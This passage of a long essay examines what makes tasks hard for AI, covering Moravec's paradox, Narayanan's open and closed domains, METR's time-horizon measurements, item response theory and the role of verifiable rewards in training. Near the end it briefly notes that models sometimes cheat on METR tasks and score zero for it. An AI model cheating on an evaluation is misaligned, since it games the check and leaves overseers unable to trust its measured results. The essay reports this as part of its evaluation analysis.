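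This shows what Erdil's theory implies for the labour market, but it does not test the theory, because the models rated the tasks without attempting them. Schaal's scores correlate at 0.72 with an earlier index of how much time GPT-4 could save on each task, but that index also relies on ratings. A test of the theory would draw tasks at random from the database and measure how often people and AI systems fail at them.

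A list of paid work is also biased. Employers rarely pay people for something a cheap machine already does, so tasks that have become easy for AI tend to drop off the list. Clerks once did long multiplication for a living, for example. But record companies and investment funds pay people to pick songs and stocks, so some of Narayanan's tasks that are hard for both people and AI would stay on it.

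### Reasoning in closed and open domains

Narayanan also disputes the contrast itself. Moravec's examples of successful reasoning included STRIPS, a program that solved problems such as how to stack blocks in a given order. Such programs apply fixed rules to symbols. They work well in closed domains such as chess, where the rules are complete and the result is clear, but fail easily in open domains such as law or scientific research, where neither is fully specified. Narayanan cites IBM's Watson as a later system that did very well in narrow demonstrations but failed in practical use.

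Reasoning in open domains requires common sense, which believers in the paradox count as easy for people and hard for AI. So Narayanan concludes that reasoning in general was never easy for computers. Moravec accepted that human reasoning rests on much older knowledge of the world. Narayanan goes further, suggesting there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without that knowledge. He also suspects that AI reasoning runs into the same limits as human reasoning, such as the amount of medical knowledge that exists or the lack of a quick way to check a legal argument.

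Another reader replied that the paradox was always about physical reality and abstractions, and compared how much information each contains. A chessboard's position fits in 32 bytes, because each of the 64 squares needs only four bits to record which of the twelve kinds of piece, if any, stands on it. The reader estimated that even exabytes (billions of gigabytes) could not fully describe the physical state of a flower.

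The reader meant this as a defence of Moravec, but it fits Narayanan's distinction quite well, since a domain is closed when someone has already reduced it to a few symbols and rules. Law is somewhere in between, because a contract is a short text, but judging whether it is good may require knowing a lot about the people and businesses involved. The distinction also applies to physical work, because a factory is much more closed than a home.

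But if open domains are reliably harder for AI, Narayanan has a rule for predicting progress. He recommends giving up on such predictions, yet he says much of his writing depends on superhuman AI reasoning being a myth. He admits that he could be wrong and that a breakthrough could come tomorrow.

### Open-ended research in 2026

In January 2026 Narayanan wrote that AI reasoning able to replace human experts in open domains such as law and science was "still very much unsolved". He then helped to test this claim for AI research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, the main research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents used Anthropic's model Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credits, and computing power for experiments. The original authors then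 reviewed the results as they would submissions to a leading conference.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents' first ideas closely resembled those of the human researchers, but the agents abandoned them because of results on small or artificial datasets. They mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and used less than half of their model credits. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got similar results.

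Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew an AI system had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for their position in this debate, and say they looked for collaborators who did not all share it. The team plans to test newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, so the result may soon be out of date.

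Kirgis and colleagues themselves list much of the evidence on the other side. In 2026 agents beat a human baseline at speeding up the training of a small language model. In a limited comparison, other agents did better than human researchers at using a weaker model to train a stronger one. In July OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, although Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page system card for the models doesn't mention this.

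An AI system called Zochi had a paper accepted at a major language-research conference in 2025. People helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues distrust such acceptances, partly because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. If each paper had a one-in-ten chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

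The first two of these successes came on tasks that a program can score automatically, which fits Narayanan's view. In his July talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he said that AI still lags far behind people in creativity, though he allowed for a few counterexamples in narrow domains such as Erdős problems, a collection of open questions in mathematics. But any success could look as if it came from a closed domain once AI has achieved it. The distinction between open and closed domains would then predict no more than Moravec's paradox does. To avoid this, researchers have to decide which tasks are open before they see the results, as Kirgis and colleagues did.

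### Computer vision and the comfort about robots

Narayanan thinks the paradox makes people too alarmed about AI reasoning and too comfortable about robots. People who believe physical skills are hard for AI may assume that robots will not threaten jobs or safety any time soon. But computer vision was also a standard example of the paradox until around 2012, when deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, dramatically improved object recognition. Narayanan notes that researchers had worked out most of the scientific ideas by the 1980s, before Moravec published *Mind Children*, but they were not yet using graphics processors, the chips that later made it practical to train large networks.

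In his July talk he nearly reversed Moravec's order, saying that AI had more or less caught up with people in how it represents what it perceives, but not in the representations people use for creativity and reasoning. Several readers of his essay disagreed, and one insisted that AI is still much worse at perception than a one-year-old.

The selection argument can explain why researchers talk so much about robots, but not why robots have lagged for so long. Researchers have been connecting cameras and mechanical arms to computers for more than fifty years, so they have not neglected the problem. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that today's humanoid robots will not become dexterous despite investments of hundreds of millions of dollars, or perhaps many billions. If he is right, the cause must be the task or the methods, since the field has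 plenty of money and attention.

The history of vision partly supports both sides. The breakthrough depended on better chips, which fits Moravec's view that weak computers were holding robots back. But it came 24 years after *Mind Children*. For most of that time, anyone who relied on the paradox would have been right about vision, though they would have had little warning of when the paradox was about to fail.

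## The view that what is harder for people is harder for AI

Moravec, Erdil and Narayanan disagree about a lot, but none of them would forecast AI progress by how hard each task is for people. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, uses almost exactly that method. It rates tasks by how long a skilled person needs to do them, and it has found that AI systems fail more often on tasks that take people longer. This is the main evidence that tasks that are harder for people are also harder for AI. It is good evidence about software, where METR gathered most of it, but it does not show how software compares with other kinds of work.

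### Human time and success on software tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as choosing which of four file names belongs to a certain type of program, take a person a few seconds. One task that takes about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. The longest take a working day or more.

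METR's staff did the shortest tasks, and paid professionals with about five years' experience on average did the longer ones. Together they made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times that successful attempts took, an average that one very slow person can't dominate. Kwa and colleagues had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

Each AI system then attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues averaged the success rates of all the systems on each task and compared this average with the logarithm of human time. On a logarithmic scale, going from 5 minutes to 10 counts as much as going from 5 hours to 10. They found a correlation of about −0.89 (an R² of about 0.80), so human time accounts for roughly 80% of the variation in success between tasks.

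Some of this strength comes from the choice of tasks and systems. The tasks run from one second to 30 hours. The shortest are single questions, while the longer ones require an AI agent to work through many steps. Success drops abruptly between the two groups. Averaging over systems as different as GPT-2 (2019) and o3 (2025) also smooths out the peculiarities of each one.

### The time horizon formula

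A system's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. To find it, Kwa and colleagues fit a curve to each system's successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t)

Here p is the probability of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the system's 50% horizon, and β is a slope that sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is the log-odds of success. The logarithm on the right is the number of doublings between t and h. When t equals h, the right side is zero and the system has an even chance of success.

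On METR's software tasks the slope averages roughly 0.6, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a follow-up from July 2025. Each doubling of a task's length then cuts the odds of success by about 45%. For a system with a 100-minute horizon, this gives:

| Length of task for people | Distance from the horizon | Log-odds | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | Two doublings below | +1.2 | 77% |
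| 100 minutes | None | 0 | 50% |
| 400 minutes | Two doublings above | −1.2 | 23% |

The curve is shallow, so a system is dependable only on tasks much shorter than those it completes half the time. A success rate of 80% means log-odds of 1.39, which at this slope requires halving the task length about 2.3 times, so the 80% horizon should be about a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues measured the 80% horizon directly and found it four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

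Length may matter partly because a longer task has more steps that all have to go right. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that this would imply a steeper curve than METR's. If every minute of a task carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, a system with a 100-minute horizon would complete a 400-minute task only 6% of the time, because it would have a 50% chance of getting through each of four 100-minute stretches. METR's curve gives 23%. One would expect a shallower curve like METR's if tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for AI, since some long tasks would then be fairly easy.

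### Tasks of the same length

Tasks that take people about the same time differ a lot in how hard they are for AI. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an example from GPT-5, whose horizon METR originally put at 2 hours and 17 minutes. For tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a slope of 0.6 implies that GPT-5 should succeed between 44% and 59% of the time. But it always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and varied from one attempt to the next only on the rest.

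The time a task takes people therefore predicts AI performance fairly well across a batch of software tasks but poorly on any single task. Something other than length separates the tasks GPT-5 always completes from those it never completes, and Kwa and colleagues found that models do worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as those in a changing environment.

How long a task takes people also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave the same few repairs to contractors and to the people who regularly maintain METR's code, and the maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. For a system with a 40-minute horizon, the formula predicts 86% success on that repair using the maintainer's time and 35% using the contractor's. The AI systems' results fit the contractors' times better, perhaps because AI systems, like the contractors,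 start without knowing the code.

Measuring human difficulty by failure instead of time would give different results again. Contractors could spend up to eight hours on a task, but their time horizon was only about an hour and a half when Kwa and colleagues calculated it in the same way as for AI. The researchers think this figure is artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early. But counting only successful attempts makes long tasks look shorter than they are, because people who would have needed more time often fail or give up.

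### The same length in another domain

In July 2025 METR applied the formula to nine existing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on software, science questions and contest mathematics. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen or a web browser.

Suppose a system has a horizon of 100 minutes for software and 2 minutes for computer use, and takes on a task in each domain that would take a person 10 minutes:

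| Domain | Horizon | Doublings between the task and the horizon | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 100 minutes | 3.3 below | 88% |
| Computer use | 2 minutes | 2.3 above | 20% |

The two tasks take people equally long, but the system fails 12% of the time on one and 80% of the time on the other. So the time a task takes people can be used to rank tasks by their difficulty for AI within a domain, but not across domains.

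Chess shows how large the differences can be. METR mentions a suggestion that chess programs plausibly have time horizons of years. If so, a position that a grandmaster could study for a month would still be easy for them. In early 2025, the best computer-use agents succeeded half the time at tasks that take a person about two minutes, such as changing a computer setting.

One reason for the poor results on computer use was that models often clicked in the wrong place. In a sample of 550 failures on OSWorld, one of the benchmarks, more than 75% involved inaccurate mouse clicks, often after the model had planned the right steps. Clicking a button is nearly effortless for people, so it adds little to the time they take on a task. But METR doubts that clicking fully explains the poor results, because models also did badly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying text.

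### When length is a poor guide

For some tasks, length hardly affects AI performance, even within a domain. On a test of questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly when the video was under two minutes long and 67.4% when it lasted 30 to 60 minutes, a small drop for a video at least 15 times as long. METR also measured length by counting only the parts of a video needed to answer the question. For GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions, each doubling of this length lowered the success rate by about 0.9 percentage points, which is statistically consistent with no effect.

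A video's length can differ from the time a person needs to answer questions about it, since a person can skip through it. METR suspects that video length fails to predict success because the questions stay about the same length and a longer video doesn't require many more steps of reasoning. This fits the idea that human time predicts success mainly where it reflects the number of steps that have to go right. Price was also a poor predictor on a set of freelance programming jobs, where the success of OpenAI's model o1 had no significant relation to what the client had paid.

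METR's comparison is less direct than its original study. For many benchmarks nobody had timed people, so METR used rough estimates. METR researcher Thomas Kwa set the times for one mathematics test by doing 28 of the problems himself. METR based the times for programming problems on how long one of its researchers had taken when preparing for job interviews. Such errors could easily shift a horizon by a factor of two, but probably not by a factor of 40.

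The comparison is also weaker evidence that human time predicts success within every domain. When a benchmark had only an overall score, METR had to assume a slope of 0.6. It left a benchmark out of the main analysis if most models had a slope below 0.25, because human time then predicts success too poorly for a horizon to mean much. The main analysis therefore partly selects for benchmarks where the method works. The remaining benchmarks also omit most of the skills used in management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States.

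### METR's measurements in 2026

In January 2026 METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. Some of the results were:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

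When METR measured the same models on a new set of tasks, GPT-5's time horizon was 55% higher than on the old set, and the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% lower. METR attributes most of the differences to the new mix of tasks and to chance, so even within software, a model's horizon depends on which tasks researchers choose.

The best models are now nearly too capable for the test to measure. The new set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. That was still the latest update in early September.

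METR has shown that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, across a range from seconds to several hours. It is mostly unknown whether a task that takes a person a month is harder for AI than one that takes a week, because hardly anyone has timed people on such tasks. This lack of timings also makes it harder to track AI progress.

### Difficulty worked out from the models' own answers

Item response theory is a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together, from right and wrong answers. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives the probability that a test-taker with ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty d:

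P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

If ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, it is 73%. METR uses the same S-shaped curve, but bases each task's difficulty on how long people take to do it. In item response theory, difficulty is estimated from the answers of the test-takers, here AI models, so researchers can then check whether the estimates match how hard people find the tasks.

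Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated the difficulty of questions in six sets, using the answers of 4,354 to 5,870 language models on each set. Newer models that were not used in the estimates also did worse on the questions estimated to be harder, so difficulty seems fairly consistent across language models.

Kordi and colleagues compared these estimates with several indicators of human difficulty, such as the school grade a question belongs to, the length of the question or answer, and the number of steps in the solution. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Most of the correlations were weak, and some were negative:

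| Indicator of human difficulty | Questions | Rank correlation with AI difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | MATH, contest mathematics | 0.56 |
| Steps in the solution | GSM8K, school word problems | 0.49 |
| Steps in the solution | MATH | −0.08 |
| Length of the answer | MMLU-Pro, academic multiple choice | −0.28 |

The highest correlation the researchers found in any of the six sets was 0.56. They conclude that what makes a task hard for language models differs from what people consider hard.

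The results from Kordi and colleagues support a narrower conclusion, because none of these indicators measures how often people fail or how long they take. A one-word answer can take an hour to find, and a question from a later school grade may only require remembering one fact. The number of steps is probably closer to human difficulty, but it predicts AI difficulty in only one of the two sets of mathematics problems. For ARC, a set of school science questions, they also had experts' ratings of easy, medium and hard. These ratings too correlated only weakly with AI difficulty. That result is less likely to be explained by a poor measure of human difficulty, although experts can misjudge what other people find hard.

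### Rated mathematics questions

*RIDE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 language models on 2,000 difficult mathematics questions, which had difficulty levels based on a scale for competition problems. The models' accuracy tended to fall as the rated difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.52 between difficulty level and average accuracy at that level.

This figure is less informative than it looks. The coefficients Li and colleagues report are exactly what a calculation from ten levels would give. With only ten points, a rank correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur by chance about one time in eight. In their much more reliable comparison of individual questions, the correlation between the rating and the models' error rate was 0.34. Using item response theory instead of the plain error rate made almost no difference.

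If every AI model answers every question, the Rasch model ranks the questions in the same order as their error rates, so the choice between these two measures of AI difficulty can't explain why the correlations with human difficulty are weak. The human ratings may be part of the problem. Researchers now use language models to apply the competition scale automatically, so some of the supposedly human ratings may not come from people.

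Li and colleagues also found that surface changes to a question, which should hardly affect people, can make it harder for AI. They trained a model to rewrite questions so that other models would fail, then looked at the rewrites that changed only the surface. One question asked how many games took place in a table tennis tournament with twice as many right-handed as left-handed players. The rewrite was almost the same except that it used the letters R and L for the numbers of players, but a model that had solved the original got it wrong. Across such rewrites, accuracy fell from 80% to 69% on easy questions and from 63% to 44% on hard ones.

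These figures probably exaggerate how much wording usually matters, because Li and colleagues trained the rewriting model to find versions that cause failures. But such differences would weaken the correlation between human and AI difficulty even if the same underlying mathematics were hard for both.

### How a narrow range weakens the correlation

The range of difficulty in a test also affects the correlation. Height predicts weight quite well among children aged 2 to 16, but much less well among ten-year-olds, who are all of similar height. In the same way, how long a task takes people can predict AI success very well across tasks from one second to 30 hours, but predict it poorly among tasks that all take about ten minutes.

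A standard formula shows how large this effect is. If r is the correlation over the full range and u is the narrower spread divided by the full spread, the correlation in the narrower range is:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

METR's R² of 0.80 corresponds to an r of 0.89 if we ignore the minus sign. Its tasks cover about 17 doublings. If they were spread evenly over those doublings and equally scattered around the trend everywhere, narrower tests would give:

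| Human time for the tasks | Doublings covered | Expected strength of the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second to 30 hours | 17 | 0.89 |
| 1 minute to 6 hours | 8.5 | 0.71 |
| 2 to 40 minutes | 4.3 | 0.46 |
| 5 to 20 minutes | 2 | 0.23 |

The relation between human time and AI success is the same in every row. Most sets of exam-style questions probably belong in the lower half of the table, so correlations of 0.2 to 0.5 would be normal for them even if METR's finding fully applied. Crude indicators of human difficulty would lower the correlations further. A poor indicator can also explain negative correlations, such as the −0.28 for answer length, which the range can't explain.

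Correlations also weaken when a test becomes too easy for a model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, METR found that the time people take to answer a question seemed to predict success well for GPT-4 Turbo but only weakly for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that answers nearly everything correctly leaves few failures to explain, and some of those may come from mistakes in the answer key. A weak correlation on such a test is therefore poor evidence that human difficulty no longer matters for the best models.

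### Comparisons with people's actual scores

Few studies have people and models do the same tasks. In *HUME*, El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge the mood or topic of short texts, rank documents by relevance and rate how similar two sentences are. They gave nine language models the same instructions. Across 19 combinations of task and language, the rank correlation between human and model scores was 0.52, so models tended to do better where people did better.

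With only 19 points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The comparison also uses average scores for whole tasks, so it can't show whether people and models struggle with the same sentences. And the tasks are scored on different scales, such as accuracy for classification and ranking quality for documents, which could make some tasks look easier for both people and models.

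People's low scores often came from unclear questions. Annotators scored only 45.8% on a task that asked them to choose the emotion in a short message. A message in which someone feels stupid when customers make dull jokes could count as sad or angry, but the answer key accepts only one. El Assadi and colleagues found that the annotators agreed only about half the time. If people and language models both lose marks on questions without a right answer, their scores will correlate even if different things are difficult for them.

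The puzzles in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* avoid this problem because their answers are not in doubt. How hard the puzzles were for people matched how hard they were for the models about as closely as the models matched one another. This is a stronger link than Kordi and colleagues found with school grades and answer lengths, although one set of puzzles can't show how general it is.

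### Long computer tasks

*OSWorld 2.0* tests the link between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI in computer use, where METR's comparison was least certain. It appeared in June 2026 and has 108 tasks, such as filling in an expense claim from receipts, bank records and emails. A typical task takes a person about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original OSWorld. The tasks have 27 checkpoints on average, and an agent completes a task only if it gets everything right.

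Agents failed more often as the tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that should take a person less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of those that should take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed a longer one. The times are annotators' estimates, but the pattern is what METR's formula predicts.

The scoring explains part of this. An agent that passed each of 27 checkpoints 95% of the time, independently of the others, would complete the whole task only 25% of the time. The best system, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks but earned 54.8% of the available points. The agents also spent less than 7% of their effort going back to correct their mistakes.

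Success in this domain is still far below success in software. If the slope is 0.6 here too and a typical task in the shortest group takes 30 minutes, a success rate of 22% implies a horizon of about 7 minutes. The estimate from the original OSWorld is similar. Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of the tasks in the corrected version of that benchmark, which, given a typical task length of two minutes, implies a horizon of about 13 minutes.

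METR's figure for the older Claude Opus 4.5 on software was 320 minutes, 25 to 45 times as long as these two estimates. The comparison is rough because the models, the scoring and the methods of estimating human time differ. But the gap between the domains seems to have remained large in 2026, even though computer use improved a great deal.

Agents also seem to fail for different reasons now. They handle clicking and typing fairly well, but they lose track of instructions, miss emails that arrive while they are working, and guess in cases where they should ask the user. A person filling in an expense claim would probably not find it hard to remember the instructions.

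This helps explain why agents did badly on almost half of the tasks predicted to be easy for people. Such a task can still involve enough of what agents do badly to make them fail.

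## The view that data and checkable answers decide what AI learns

The time a task takes people predicts AI success fairly well within software, but it can't explain why AI systems did so much worse at operating a computer than at programming one. Several AI researchers look for the explanation in how developers train the systems. They hold that AI improves fastest at tasks where people have left plenty of examples and a program can easily check answers, and that how good people are at the task is secondary. The most important factor, in their view, is verifiability, which is how easily and reliably someone can check an answer and use the result as a training signal.

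### From examples to practice

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of human-written text. It picks up facts, styles and methods of solving problems because these help it predict the text. A skill is easier to learn this way if people have often written about it.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes the later stages of training in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025). From about 2022, developers also trained models on examples of good answers and then on people's judgements of which answers were better. In 2025 they added another major stage, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards.

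Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name for this version of it. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a fixed program checks each one. If x is the problem and y is an answer, the reward is:

v(x, y) = α if y is correct, and 0 otherwise

Here α is a fixed positive number. A training algorithm then makes the model more likely to write answers like the ones that earned the reward, without anyone having to show it how to solve the problem.

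For mathematics, the checking program can be simple. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), the model has to put its final result in a marked box. The program compares the contents of the last box with the known result and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. It ignores the reasoning before the box.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and four of them are right, each earning a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.25. In one common version of the method, the algorithm scores each attempt by subtracting the average from its reward, so a right attempt gets +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. Training then makes right attempts more likely and wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

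Examples still matter even when a program can check the answers. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. With a 0.1% success rate, the chance is 1.6%. Pretraining usually has to get a model to succeed sometimes before practice can help much.

### Wei on solving and checking

The AI researcher Jason Wei made the case for verifiability in July 2025, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. He starts by observing that some tasks are much easier to check than to solve. A sudoku takes a long time to complete, but anyone can quickly check the answer. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as much work to check as to solve. Sometimes checking is harder. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

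Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He expects AI to solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify", and he lists five properties that make a task suitable for training. They explain why programming is so much easier to practise than law. A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code on a known input and compares the result with the correct one. Judging a legal argument is very different:

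| Wei's property | Unit tests for a piece of code | Judging a legal argument |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on what a good solution is | Yes, if they agree on the tests | Often not, even among experienced lawyers |
| A check takes seconds | Usually | No, a careful reading may take hours and a court case months |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Only with many lawyers |
| The check closely follows quality | Fairly closely | Less so, because a court's decision also depends on the facts and the other side |
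| Solutions are easy to rank | Yes, by the share of tests they pass | Only roughly |

Nobody can rerun a trial to see whether a different argument would have worked better. Developers could ask a lawyer or another AI model to judge the arguments instead, but even a small error rate can badly distort training. Suppose a model writes a good argument 1% of the time, and the judge approves all good arguments and 5% of bad ones. Only 17% of the approved arguments would be good, so training would mostly reinforce bad ones. If the model wrote a good argument half the time, 95% of the arguments approved by the same judge would be good. Unreliable checks are therefore most harmful for tasks that AI still does badly.

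One remedy is to split the judgement into smaller questions. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates how feasible it is to train AI on occupational tasks by reinforcement learning, and treats subjective tasks as feasible if developers can break them into checkable criteria. For a legal argument, a program could check that every cited case exists, and an AI model could judge whether the argument answers the other side's main point. But an argument could meet all such criteria and still fail to persuade a court.

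Wei points out that developers can also make a task easier to check by preparing for it, for example by writing an answer key or a good set of test cases. *UI-Mate* (2026) does this for computer use, which most people find easy. Writing checkable tasks by hand is expensive because the instruction, the starting state of the computer and the checking program all have to fit together. The developers of *UI-Mate* generate them automatically. If R is the checking program, E₀ the starting state and E* a state in which the task is complete, every task has to satisfy:

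R(E₀) = 0 and R(E*) = 1

A checking program can pass this test and still reject other good solutions or accept bad ones, so the developers test and repair it separately.

Even unit tests miss part of what people want from code. On 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, METR (2025) found that AI agents often wrote working code that nobody could use as it stood, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the software's maintainers would not have accepted many of the changes that passed the automated tests in a popular programming benchmark. METR doesn't consider this a fundamental limit on the agents, which might do better with human feedback.

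Wei's main evidence for his law is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and AI has solved them so far. But he notes that a benchmark that is hard to check would be unlikely to become popular. This is much like the selection problem that Narayanan sees in Moravec's paradox. Researchers have long records of progress on checkable tasks and very little to compare them with. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around when the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warns that it may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. Its measures mostly cover programming and mathematics.

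### Karpathy on specifying and verifying

In *Verifiability*, Karpathy (2025) writes that the best predictor of whether computers would affect a job in the 1980s was whether someone could specify every step, as in typing or bookkeeping. He argues that the best predictor is now whether AI can practise the task, because developers can set a goal and let training find a program that meets it. To practise, AI must be able to start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently and receive rewards automatically. Karpathy expects AI to progress quickly in mathematics, code and anything resembling a puzzle, and more slowly in creative and strategic work and in tasks that combine knowledge of the world with common sense.

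His distinction explains the history of arithmetic better than Wei's law does. Adding two 900-digit numbers is about as hard to check as to do, yet computers mastered arithmetic before almost anything else because programmers could specify every step. The order in which machines overtake people may therefore depend on how engineers build them at the time.

In a 2026 talk, published as *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy added that a task has to be one that "labs care" about. For example, GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5. Karpathy attributes much of this improvement to a large amount of chess data that OpenAI had added to the training material, though some people took the improvement as a sign of general progress. He also notes that a model that can reorganise 100,000 lines of code may still advise someone to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, even though they need to bring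 the car.

The addition is plausible, but it makes the view harder to test. If AI does badly at a checkable task, someone can always say developers didn't care enough about it. Karpathy also thinks almost everything can be made checkable to some extent, even writing, which a panel of AI models could judge. A fair test would rate tasks by how checkable they are, how much data is available and how much training effort they got, before anyone looked at how well AI does them.

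### Greenblatt on cheap checks and new ideas

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a narrower rule in April 2026. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he argues that AI agents are strongest at software tasks that can be checked easily and with few resources, and that need few ideas not already on the internet (Greenblatt, 2026).

He tentatively estimated that by March 2026 the best public models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on such tasks, if they could spend about as much as a person would cost. This is around 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks; he had expected about four times. He thinks the tasks they complete 90% of the time are much shorter.

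These estimates come from demonstrations, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely on its own, and from Greenblatt's trials. In two software projects that might take people 3 to 30 years of work, the agents seemed to do the equivalent of 3 to 12 months of human work, though the code was low quality. On an AI research problem that others had already worked on extensively, they made progress equivalent to a few days to a little over a week of human work. They were poor at finding good ideas and at choosing which to pursue.

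Greenblatt thinks easy checks help in two ways. Developers can use them in training, and an agent can use them while it works, by writing tests, running them and fixing whatever fails, so an early mistake in a long task seldom ruins the task. He suspects that agents gain much more from checking their own work than from developers' ability to check it during training. If so, training, which Wei and Karpathy emphasise, may be the smaller part of the explanation.

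### A test on METR's tasks

In 2026 a researcher tested ideas like Greenblatt's on METR's time-horizon tasks, to find out what makes a task easier or harder for AI than expected from how long it takes people. GPT-5.4 explored each task's files with the same tools an agent would have, then graded the task on about 25 properties, mostly with a yes or no. These included whether an agent can check its score with little effort, whether the task resembles ones that developers train models on, whether known methods are enough, and whether the task breaks down into much shorter ones.

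The researcher measured AI difficulty by how far success rates deviated from the time-horizon curve:

deviation = success rate the curve predicts − actual success rate

If the curve predicts a 59% success rate and a model succeeds 80% of the time, the deviation is −21 percentage points, which means the task is easier for AI than its length suggests. The researcher averaged the deviations of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The researcher left out very short tasks because recent models nearly always complete them.

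Before running the full analysis, the researcher named the three properties that seemed most promising. One was Greenblatt's rule without the restriction to software: the agent can estimate its score with little effort, and the task needs no new ideas. Another was whether an agent could succeed by combining known methods and improving its score step by step, or the task was too straightforward to need this. All three had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect was the opposite of what was expected. Of all the properties, only whether known methods were sufficient had a significant effect in the expected direction, and it was barely significant on one of three statistical measures.

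The researcher still thinks AI agents are unusually strong at some kinds of task, and suggests that METR's set of tasks was too narrow to show it. A program can score all of them, so they hardly differ in whether developers could use them for training. This would weaken any correlation with verifiability.

METR (2026) notes that the tasks are also all self-contained, while most projects that take people months require collaboration. A forum post from December 2025, *How to game the METR plot*, points out that many of the tasks that take people 1.5 to 3.5 hours are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering, which AI companies deliberately train their models to do.

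The method may also have hidden an effect. GPT-5.4 graded the tasks without seeing reference solutions, and a yes or no only crudely records how much creativity a task needs. Models score zero when they cheat, even on tasks they could have done without cheating. Errors in the human times also directly distort the deviations. Or several properties may matter at once and be too closely connected to separate.

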